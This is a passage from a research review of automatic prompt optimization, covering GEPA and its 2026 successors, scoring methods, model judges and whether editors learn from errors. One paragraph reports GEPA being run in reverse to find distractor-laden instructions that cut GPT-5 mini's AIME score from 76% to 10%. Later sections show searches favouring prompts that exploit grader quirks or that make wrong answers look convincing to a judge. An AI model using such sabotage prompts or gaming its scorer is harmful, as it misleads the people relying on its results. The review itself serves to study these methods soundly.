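| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

GEPA first finds the top score on each question. A and C tie for it on questions 1 and 2, A alone has it on question 3, and B alone has it on question 4. GEPA then removes any prompt that another prompt *dominates* by scoring at least as high on every question and higher on at least one. A dominates C, but nothing dominates B, because only B gets question 4 right. The remaining prompts form a Pareto frontier.

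GEPA picks the next prompt to edit at random, in proportion to how many questions each remaining prompt leads on. A leads on three and B leads on one, so GEPA picks A 75% of the time and B 25%. It never picks C, even though C's average is twice B's, because A can do everything C can. B may contain an instruction that A lacks. If GEPA always edited the prompt with the best average, it would have to rediscover that instruction from A's errors.

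The weakness of this rule is that B may have succeeded by chance. If question 4 is so hard that any prompt gets it right only one time in ten, the first prompt to do so will stay in the pool and take up part of the budget.

Despite the risk, the rule did better than two alternatives in the one comparison that Agrawal and colleagues ran. They used Qwen3 8B on four tasks and changed only how GEPA chose the prompt to edit. Choosing from the frontier raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt and 5.1 for a beam of four, as in ProTeGi.

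An optional step called Merge combines members of the pool. If two descendants of the same prompt have improved different parts of a system, Merge builds a system that takes the improved part from each.

### What GEPA gained, and against what

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods on six tasks. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and changes the model's weights to make the better-scoring ones more likely. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimizer that searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to find and combine several Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests whether it follows precise rules for its output, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without leaking private data. The other two tasks are sets of math problems. The table gives test scores out of 100.

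| Task | Qwen3 8B, seed | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
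| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

With Qwen3 8B, GEPA finished 6 points above GRPO on average. More than half of that lead comes from HotpotQA, where GRPO gained one point in 24,000 runs and a rewritten prompt gained 20. GRPO's small gain looks more like training that didn't work well on that task than a limit of reinforcement learning. However, GEPA kept a similar lead when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights on a version of HoVer. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME, a high school math competition, and a later study found no gain from GEPA on AIME.

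Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 runs but kept searching, with a total budget of 3,593 runs. Across the six tasks, its budget averaged 3,936 runs, about a sixth of GRPO's. IFBench is also an odd task for measuring efficiency, since GEPA gained less than two points there and GRPO lost one. GEPA also gets more information from each run. GRPO receives only a number, whereas GEPA's editor also receives the trace and, on HotpotQA, a list of the documents that the system still needs to find.

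Agrawal and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the aggregate score by 12.2 points without Merge and 13.3 points with it. Both gains were more than twice MIPROv2's 5.6 points. With Qwen3 8B, however, adding Merge lowered GEPA's average score from 54.9 to 52.4.

Qwen3 8B gained 9.6 points in these experiments from prompts it wrote itself, a much better result than the older small models got when they optimized their own prompts with OPRO. The reason may be that Qwen3 is a better model, that revising a prompt from errors is easier than generating one from scores, or both. The prompts Qwen3 8B wrote for itself also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, more than MIPROv2 did by optimizing prompts for GPT-4.1 mini directly. Much of their content must therefore be useful advice about the tasks rather than wording that happens to suit one model.

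Agrawal and colleagues ran the same search in reverse, using GEPA to look for instructions that made GPT-5 mini do worse on AIME without contradicting the task or leaving out anything needed to solve it. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins with a rule about how to format the answer. It cut the model's score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of giving its answer.

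### Editors in 2026

In GEPA, fixed code decides which prompt to edit, how many questions to run and when to accept a rewrite. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves those decisions to the editor. Its system, ReASearch, is an agent with tools for running the target on chosen questions, testing a prompt on the validation set and analyzing past results in Python. The agent keeps a file of lessons about what worked, what failed and what to try next. The validation tool returns only an average score, so the agent can't tailor its prompt to individual validation questions. At the end, the agent reviews the whole history and picks a final prompt, which need not be the one with the highest validation score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks done from a command line, GPT-5 scored 35.6% with the original prompt, 42.2% with GEPA's and 53.3% with ReASearch's.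 Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the editor and the same number of target runs. On the three other prompt tasks, ReASearch's lead over GEPA was less than two points.

An editor shown only three questions may fix an error that rarely occurs. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) run the target on the whole training set before each edit. A model writes up to three diagnoses of every wrong answer, software groups similar diagnoses, and the editor receives a report on the most common kinds of failure, along with the reports from earlier rounds. With GPT-5 as the editor and GPT-4.1 as the target, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. The method seems to need a strong editor, since its average over three tasks fell from 74.3 to 68.5 when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5. The same switch barely affected GEPA,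 which scored 61.5 and 61.3. GEPA started from lower-scoring prompts on two of the three tasks, so the two methods' final scores aren't directly comparable.

An editor given only failures can also break answers that were right. In Koh, Zhan and colleagues' *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026), the editor compares a group of related failures with similar questions that the target answered correctly. The method accepts the resulting edit only if the validation score improves. On 500 HotpotQA test questions, one such edit raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 51.4% to 60.4%, fixing 54 answers and breaking 9. An edit based only on the failures fixed 35, broke 19 and reached 54.6%. Picking failures and successes at random worked nearly as well as picking related ones, at 59.0%, so including successes probably mattered more than how the researchers chose them. Successes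 seem to help only as a contrast to failures, since edits based on correct answers alone sharply lowered accuracy in *STEVE*.

The edit that fixed those 54 answers told the target to return only the exact short answer, with no explanation. In many of the failures, the target had found the answer but lost the point for how it wrote it, such as by giving a full sentence where the answer key had a name.

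This may help explain why the gains reported for GEPA on HotpotQA differ so much. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on that benchmark, as did all three of the 2026 papers.

| Source | Target | Before GEPA | After GEPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 38.0 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (GPT-5 as editor) | GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 64.4 | 17.8 |
| Koh and colleagues (light version of GEPA) | GPT-4.1 mini | 51.4 | 57.0 | 5.6 |
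| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0 | 65.8 | 2.8 |

GEPA added less when the starting score was higher. This pattern is only suggestive, because the four experiments used different editors, budgets and ways of finding documents. But three of them used the same target model, and its starting score still ranged from 38 to 63. A gain of 31 points on this benchmark probably reflects the flaws in the starting setup at least as much as the quality of the editor.

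## Scorers: test runs, likelihoods and model judgements

A prompt search improves only what its scorer measures, which on HotpotQA is partly the format of the answer. Scorers also differ in what information they require.

| Scorer | What it needs | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Questions with known answers | Rejecting a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Answer probabilities | Known answers, and access to the target's probabilities | Rejecting a good prompt because of one very improbable answer |
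| A trained ranker | Records of how prompts did on other tasks | Misranking prompts for an unfamiliar kind of task |
| A judging model | Enough knowledge to tell good answers from bad | Accepting a fluent wrong answer |

### Scoring against known answers

*Execution accuracy* is the share of questions that the target gets right under prompt *p*:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[M(p,x_i)=y_i]$$

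The bracket is 1 if the target's answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Some tasks need a looser match. For example, the program may have to ignore word order when the answer is a list of words.

Zhou and colleagues also considered a softer score for APE, the average *log probability* that the target gives to the known answer:

$$\mathrm{LogP}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_M(y_i\mid p,x_i)$$

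Log probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. It was expected to help most with poor candidates, since it can still rank fifty prompts that all score 0% on accuracy.

Here is a case where two prompts tie on accuracy. The numbers are the probabilities that the target gives to the correct antonym.

| Question | Correct answer | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| won | lost | 0.90 | 0.60 |
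| tall | short | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| scarce | abundant | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| frugal | wasteful | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Suppose a wrong word is more probable than the right one on each of the last two questions. With greedy decoding, both prompts then score 2 out of 4. But the average log probability is −0.61 for A and −2.16 for B, and if the target samples its answers at temperature 1, A will average 60% correct and B about 32%.

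Selecting prompts by log probability can also favour the wrong one. Suppose prompt C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on three questions and 0.0001 on the fourth. Prompt D gives it 0.4 on all four, but a wrong answer always gets 0.5. With greedy decoding, C scores 3 out of 4 and D scores 0. Yet D has the better average log probability, −0.92 against −2.57, because C's very low probability on the fourth question outweighs its advantage on the other three. An error in the answer key can have the same effect, since a prompt that leads the target to give the true answer a high probability will leave the false entry with a tiny one. Averaging the probabilities themselves would put C ahead by 52.5% to 40%.

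The method also works poorly for targets that reason before they answer. A target prompted with "Let's think step by step" starts with an explanation, so the probability of the answer coming straight after the question is a poor predictor of the answer it will reach by reasoning.

Any score a search uses holds only for the conditions of the test. Zhou and colleagues chose instructions by their accuracy without worked examples. On three of 24 tasks, adding examples to the chosen instruction made the target model perform worse. They suspected that the instructions had overfitted to the setting without examples.

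### A ranker trained on other tasks

Someone with a new task may have only two or three solved examples, too few to compare prompts. *Auto-Instruct* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tried to make up for the missing test questions with data from other tasks. It used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to write 21 instructions for each task in various styles, and added the original human-written one. A much smaller model, FLAN-T5-Large, then judged whether each instruction was a good one for a given question. The score *Q* was the model's logit for the word "yes", which is its raw output before conversion to a probability.

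They trained this ranker on about 122,000 examples from 575 tasks. For each example, they ran the target under the candidate instructions and measured how closely each answer overlapped with the correct one, which gave a list of results *r*. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma(r)\,\|\,\sigma(Q)\big)$$

where *B* is a batch of examples, σ turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and KL measures how far apart two such lists are. The loss is zero when the ranker's shares match the shares that the instructions earned. On a new task, the ranker needs no answers, and it can choose a different instruction for every question.

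The table gives results for text-davinci-003 on 91 tasks from SuperNI, the collection that supplied the training tasks, and on 27 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. SuperNI scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and BBH scores measure accuracy.

| How the instruction was chosen | SuperNI, 3 examples | BBH, 3 examples | SuperNI, no examples | BBH, no examples |
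|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instruction | 60.9 | 50.3 | 46.8 | 45.6 |
| At random | 61.6 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| By testing on the 3 examples | 62.0 | 51.2 | – | – |
| By text-davinci-003 itself | 61.7 | 52.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |
| By the trained ranker | 64.4 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 47.4 |

The ranker clearly helped on SuperNI, but on BBH with three examples it did no better than asking text-davinci-003 to choose the instruction. The SuperNI test tasks were of different types from the training tasks but came from the same collection, so some of what the ranker learned may apply only to that collection. Even on SuperNI, the ranker gained only 2.7 points, while the best of 22 instructions should beat the average by roughly six, given a standard deviation between instructions of 3.1 points on a typical task with examples.

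Without worked examples, text-davinci-003 chose slightly worse instructions than random selection did. That model is long out of date, but the result is a reason to be wary of grading prompts by reading them. Newer methods mostly have a model judge the answers a prompt produces instead.

### Comparing outputs without labels

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPO, which needs three questions but no reference answers. The target answers the questions under the current prompt. The optimizer reads the prompt and the answers and writes a new prompt, and the target answers the questions again. A judging model then compares the two sets of answers four times, in random order, and SPO keeps the winning prompt. Ten rounds cost about $0.15.

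With GPT-4o mini as both target and judge, SPO averaged 66.9 over five tasks. Plain questions averaged 61.6, the best handwritten prompt 65.0, and OPRO, which uses known answers, 66.6 at a cost of $4.51. SPO's lead over OPRO is too small to mean much, but matching it without known answers is impressive. SPO matched OPRO even on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that GPT-4o mini mostly gets wrong. SPO raised the score there from 38.9 to 43.6 and OPRO raised it to 43.3, though with only about 200 questions neither gain is very certain.

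A good final prompt doesn't prove that the judge graded well, because the optimizer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may write decent prompts most of the time anyway. The choice of judge seemed to matter on one task, which asks whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. With Claude 3 Haiku as the target, the final prompt scored 82.0 with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 68.2 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Xiang and colleagues report two different scores, 82.0 and 89.7, for what looks like the same combination of models, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the judge.

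Comparisons have a practical advantage over marks out of ten. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when 12 judging models rated single answers, their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale, which makes ties more likely. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points to another cause of ties. A judge usually reports only its most probable mark, so an answer with a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9 gets the same mark as one with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The same loss of information makes execution accuracy coarser than log probability.

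Comparing every pair of prompts soon takes a lot of computation, since 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) therefore treats the search as a "dueling bandit" problem, where the aim is to find a good prompt with as few comparisons as possible. *UPA* (2026) gets more information from each comparison by letting the judge choose among five verdicts, from "A much better" to "B much better".

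A model that judges prompts also needs criteria. Sun and Wu (2026), in *Prompt Optimization with Minimal Unlabeled Input via Meta-Reasoning*, start from a task description, an answer format and one unlabeled question. Their system, MR.PEA, has a model write problem-solving strategies and criteria for good answers. Each round, the model invents a new question with a reference answer, revises the prompt, and compares the old and new prompts on that question using its own criteria. Sun and Wu used GPT-4.1 nano for every role.

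On 22 BBH tasks, MR.PEA averaged 79.1%, SPO 73.7% and plain questions 58.9%. Removing the criteria lowered accuracy on each of five tasks, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. OPRO scored 65.0%, but Sun and Wu used OPRO prompts already published for other models, so the comparison isn't a fair test of labels against no labels. Answers counted only if they were inside the required tags, so better formatting may explain some of the gains.

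Sun and Wu also tested GLaPE, which gives a prompt a higher score when the target's repeated answers agree. The answers also agree when the target makes the same mistake every time. GLaPE then adjusts the scores by comparing answers across prompts. It scored 58.1% on BBH, slightly below plain questions, and 81.5% on GSM8K, compared with 87.2% for plain questions.

### Judges and questions they cannot answer

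A model that judges answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges, choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

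The table splits the results by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly. It gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, expert reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
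| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on questions it had failed. Giving the judge an expert's answer as a reference restored most of the agreement on these questions, so any extra difficulty in marking them can't fully explain the drop. On questions that GPT-4o had failed, using its own answer as the reference reduced agreement further, from 0.30 to 0.16. Current models could answer many more of these questions, but the same problem should recur on questions beyond their knowledge.

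A reference answer has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had checked, and 0.69 with an expert's own answer. A deliberately wrong reference lowered agreement to 0.21. Unchecked references are risky. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the older benchmark, 15 were wrong or badly reasoned. The same risk applies to MR.PEA when GPT-4.1 nano writes the reference answers.

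A judge can miss an error when it lacks a document that the target had. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about adding a second floor to a house and replied that they gave no basis for a cost estimate. A judge that saw only this reply approved it all three times. When it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, it flagged the error. On a benchmark of such checks, where 0.5 is chance, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but showing a judge the source improved scores far more than using a more expensive judge.

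Kumar and colleagues also found that references do not always help judges. Seeing a correct answer helped them on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many summaries are acceptable, placing a correct summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, meaning the judges' complaints became much less likely to point to real errors.

Acting on an uninformed judge's criticism can be worse than doing nothing. In a test of instruction following, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share from the original 84% to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. Few real judges are that badly informed, but comments from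 a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much. The test covered only revisions of answers, but an editor that rewrites a prompt using such comments could also make it worse.

### When the judge shares the target's mistakes

A judge can make many errors and still rank prompts correctly, as long as its errors don't favor one prompt. Suppose it accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. A prompt with true accuracy *a* then gets the score

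$$ta+f(1-a)=f+(t-f)\,a$$

If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, a true gap of ten points between two prompts appears as six points. If *f* rises to 0.7 because the judge shares many of the target's false beliefs, the gap appears as two points, which sampling error can easily hide.

The judge can rank two prompts in the wrong order if one of them makes wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers under both prompts (*t* = 0.9). The first prompt has a true accuracy of 70% and scores 72%, because the judge also accepts 30% of its wrong answers. The second has a true accuracy of 60% but tells the target to explain every step confidently. If the judge then accepts 70% of its wrong answers, the second prompt scores 82%, and the search keeps the worse prompt.

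Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how often models accept wrong answers from themselves and from others, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They use *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the overall accuracy of the model that wrote them. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. They accepted more of another model's wrong answers when its solutions resembled their own. Better problem solvers were not better at checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, and Llama 3 models in 1–2%.

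This is a problem for the label-free methods, because SPO's main experiments and MR.PEA both used one model as target and judge. Choosing a judge from another company should help, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that a model called Jev Noul made when grading answers to health questions. Three language models repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The middle verdict of the three never beat the best single judge, although the researchers picked that judge on the same data, which favors it.

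### When checking is easier than solving

The usual reply is that a judge can recognize a correct answer without being able to produce one. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes.

Lu and colleagues found that this advantage depends on the task. Checking helped models more on Sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication or questions about science, social science and everyday facts. Checking a matrix product offered no comparable shortcut, and checking the answer to a factual question takes about the same knowledge as answering it.

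*Hard2Verify* (2025) found something similar in harder mathematics. Three frontier models each wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, and all three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, this comparison overstates a model's ability to check when most of its steps are wrong. If only 20% of the steps are right, a judge that rejects everything is correct 80% of the time.

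For facts, the evidence is more favorable to judges than Lu and colleagues' results suggest. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. They then asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it judged a true score and a false one separately, it would accept only the true one about 70% of the time and only the false one about 2%.

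One likely reason for the disagreement is that the factual benchmarks Lu and colleagues used are normally multiple choice. A model that picks from a list already has to recognize the answer, so a separate check adds little. The wrong answers also differed, since Davidson and colleagues made theirs by altering true facts, whereas Lu and colleagues' judges assessed mistakes made by models. Another model is more likely to accept such mistakes as correct, and they are the kind a judge has to assess in a prompt search.

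Model judges are particularly weak on outdated facts. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace one fact with another, the models stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge like that couldn't tell a prompt that produces current answers from one that produces outdated ones.

For open-ended tasks, checking an answer can be harder than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a writer needs only one acceptable answer, while a judge may have to decide borderline cases. A simple rule can make checking easy even when there are infinitely many right answers, as with odd numbers. Summaries and advice have no such rule, and these are also the tasks for which people most often lack an answer key and use a judging model.

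## Whether editors learn from errors or repeat what they already believe

A rising score is weak evidence that an editor learned anything from the target's errors, because the editor may have written sensible advice from its prior knowledge of the task and the scorer may have kept the best of that advice.

The exact question is whether the revised prompts would be worse if someone replaced the errors or hid them. Let *O*(*p*, *E*) be the prompt that an editor writes after reading prompt *p* and errors *E*, and let *E′* be the replacement, which may be empty. The value of the errors is

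$$V=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}(O(p,E))]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}(O(p,E'))]$$

where Acc is accuracy on held-out questions. The averages are over many attempts, since an editor writes something different each time. If *V* is zero, the editor would have done just as well without the errors.

The answer depends on what the replacement leaves out. A recorded error contains a question, its correct answer and the target's wrong answer. If only the wrong answers are fake, the editor can still learn what the task is from the questions and correct answers. If the editor sees no examples, *V* also includes the value of seeing what the questions look like.

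### Real errors against invented ones

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* GPT-4 wrote prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. The four tasks were counting the objects in a list, working out whether walking directions lead back to the start, spotting sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits a given answer. Each search began with ten prompts. At each of ten steps, the search kept five prompts and GPT-4 wrote two new versions of each, for a total of 110. When GPT-4 worked as an editor, it read four errors at a time.

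Ma and colleagues first compared editing prompts in response to errors with just rewording them. They repeatedly applied APE's resampling step, in which the optimizer rephrases a prompt without seeing any errors. On many tasks, this did about as well as ProTeGi and two more elaborate editing methods. Those two didn't clearly improve on ProTeGi either.

They then tried invented errors, with Llama as the only target. They replaced Llama's answer to every training question with a wrong one and drew the "errors" at random from the whole set. The questions and correct answers were still real, but the errors no longer showed which questions Llama had failed. On the walking task, accuracy rose from 51% to about 62% with both real and invented errors. Across two editing methods and four tasks, the searches gained roughly 6 to 14 points, and the best scores with the two kinds of error were never more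 than a point apart.

The real wrong answers may have contained little useful information. The walking task has only two possible answers, so anyone who knows the right one also knows the wrong one. Wrong answers are more informative in the counting task, where a total that is one too low hints at what the target missed. Counting was also the only task where Ma and colleagues saw slightly lower performance with invented errors.

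The measurements could also have hidden a modest difference. With 200 test questions, the standard error of a 62% score is 3.4 points, and the sarcasm task had only 106 questions. Ma and colleagues compared the highest *test* scores that each search reached. Each search produced many prompts, so even an editor that learned nothing had a good chance of producing one that scored well. Rewording did about as well as editing, which suggests that an editor had little room to show an advantage on these tasks.

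### Complaints that repeat

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the editor's complaints about the object-counting prompts into groups, of which they list 13. One of the two most common complaints was that the prompt failed to explain that "a" or "an" means one. It made up 12% of complaints when the editor saw invented errors, 20% when it saw Llama's real errors and 22.7% when it saw GPT-3.5's. The groups largely overlapped across the three conditions, and complaints unique to one condition generally made up less than 2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the editor was making educated guesses from its knowledge of the task. The real errors may still have had some influence, given the rise from 12% to 20%.

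The editor also repeated itself. At the second step, 58% of its criticisms matched an earlier one in the same prompt's history, and by the ninth step 98% did. In one case, the prompt already instructed the target to pay particular attention to "a" and "an" because they imply one item, but the editor still listed this as unclear.

Some of that repetition is inevitable with only 13 groups. An editor that picked three complaints at random at each step, with every group equally likely, would repeat itself 21% of the time at the second step and 85% of the time by the ninth. The 58% at the second step is therefore stronger evidence of repetition beyond chance than the 98% at the end. Repeating a complaint can also be correct, for example when the prompt says that "an" means one and the target keeps failing to apply that rule.

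### Useful revisions that the target ignored

Some revisions helped. Ma and colleagues took the prompts that ProTeGi had selected after its first or second step and reworded each one repeatedly to find its best wording. On most tasks, the best result beat both ProTeGi's best prompt and the best rewording of the original prompts. So the editor had added useful content but often worded it badly. Prompts from the second step were not consistently better than those from the first.

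This comparison slightly favors the edited prompts, because it compares the better of two searches with a single search. It also can't show where the useful content came from, since GPT-4 might have written the same advice without reading any errors.

A separate test measured how often the targets followed a new instruction. GPT-4 inserted one of two easily checked instructions into prompts from different stages of the search, either to include the word "Alright" or to repeat the question before answering it. Llama followed the instruction 52% of the time with the original prompts and 25% after four steps of editing. GPT-3.5 followed it between 27% and 39% of the time. An editor could therefore have diagnosed an error correctly and written the right fix without improving the results.

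The insertions may also have made the targets less likely to follow their existing instructions. In one example, Llama repeated the question as instructed but then gave its answer in the wrong format. Ma and colleagues report that the target had followed the insertion at least once in 83–100% of the cases where an insertion increased format errors. This is weak evidence that following the insertions caused the errors, because a target that follows an insertion a quarter of the time will almost always follow it at least once over a whole training set.

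As a remedy, they proposed making errors easier to locate. In their method, Automatic Behavior Optimization, the prompt lists numbered steps and includes a worked example that carries out each step. The editor has to find the step that went wrong and break it into smaller ones. In one answer, Llama listed every quantity correctly but added 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 and got 10 instead of 11. The editor then told it to keep a running total. Llama's accuracy at counting objects rose from 48.5% to 86.0% after one revision and 88.5% after two. On the walking task it rose from 61.0% to 89.0%.

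In that example, the editor seems to have used what it read, since the arithmetic slip was visible and the revision addressed it. But Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with invented errors, and GPT-4 could have known that a weak model adds more reliably one number at a time without seeing the slip. Llama's accuracy also depended heavily on the worked example. When Ma and colleagues removed it and told Llama to follow the instructions strictly, accuracy at counting fell to 38.5%.

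### Hiding the errors

Those targets are long out of date. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, ran a broader test with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, as both target and editor. Their search resembles GEPA's. In each of 20 rounds, the target answers 20 training questions and the editor writes five new prompts, usually reading three of the answers before writing each one. A new prompt normally has to beat the old one on three questions before it is scored on the validation set.

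Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies on five datasets: two sets of competition math problems, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), HotpotQA, and IFBench (an instruction-following test). The table shows the change in test score from the seed prompt, in percentage points.

| Strategy | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | GPQA | HotpotQA | IFBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures-only: three wrong answers | 33.7 | 7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
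| Balanced-mix: wrong and right answers | 28.2 | 6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Alternating: examples every other round | 12.6 | 3.6 | −2.7 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| With-knowledge: random answers, domain facts requested | 12.9 | 4.7 | −0.9 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| No-examples+Val: nothing shown, new prompts tested | 12.2 | 5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| No-knowledge: random answers, domain facts forbidden | 10.5 | 6.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
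| Natural-mix: three random answers | 13.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| LLM-judge: random answers, a model picks the new prompt | 8.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| No-examples: nothing shown, new prompts untested | 6.8 | 5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |

Scores rose more when the editor saw the errors (8.0 points for Failures-only) than when they were hidden (1.4 for No-examples), but LiveBench-Math accounts for about four fifths of that gap, and the two mathematics sets together for about nine tenths. No-examples also skipped the three-question test and sent its first new prompt straight to validation. No-examples+Val is a fairer control because it hides the examples but keeps the test, and it gained 4.5 points. Without LiveBench-Math, its average gain was 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 for Failures-only.

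The cleanest comparison is between Natural-mix and No-examples+Val. Both tested new prompts on randomly chosen questions, and they differed only in whether the editor had read any answers. No-examples+Val, whose editor had read none, did better by just under a point on average, although Natural-mix did better on three of the five datasets. Ma and colleagues found a similar result with a different model and with the examples hidden completely.

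New prompts also faced an easier test under Failures-only. Zhou and Cheng tested each one on the same three questions that the editor had read. Under Failures-only, the old prompt had failed all three, so on most of the datasets the new prompt needed only one correct answer to pass. If the target had an even chance of answering each question correctly, a useless edit would pass 87.5% of the time, compared with 34% for randomly chosen questions. Validation would still reject most useless edits, but more good edits would also reach validation. Some of the gain from showing failures may therefore come from the easier test rather than from what the editor read.

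Each figure also comes from a single search. On HotpotQA, six of the nine strategies kept the seed prompt, yet their scores ranged from 0 to 1.3 points below its original score. That spread reflects only variation in the target's answers. Results would probably vary much more if the whole search were repeated.

### What the mathematics errors taught

The gain of 33.7 points on LiveBench-Math is too large to dismiss as noise, and the final prompts suggest that much of it came from matching the answer format the grader accepted. Some of the multiple-choice questions tell the target to write the letter of its answer five times, but the grading program rejected "EEEEE" and accepted "E". The Failures-only prompt tells the target to ignore the request and put a single letter in the answer box. The Balanced-mix prompt quotes the grader's feedback and states that the box should contain one letter.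 Those two prompts gained 33.7 and 28.2 points, and no other prompt gained more than 13.3.

The prompts that the editor wrote without examples also asked for a single letter, because the task description did. But they didn't tell the target to disregard the question's own instruction, and an editor that hadn't seen the grader's feedback had no reason to add that. The editor did learn from errors here, but it learned a quirk of the grading program, not mathematics. The Failures-only prompt also warns against reaching the output limit, which the grader counted as a failure.

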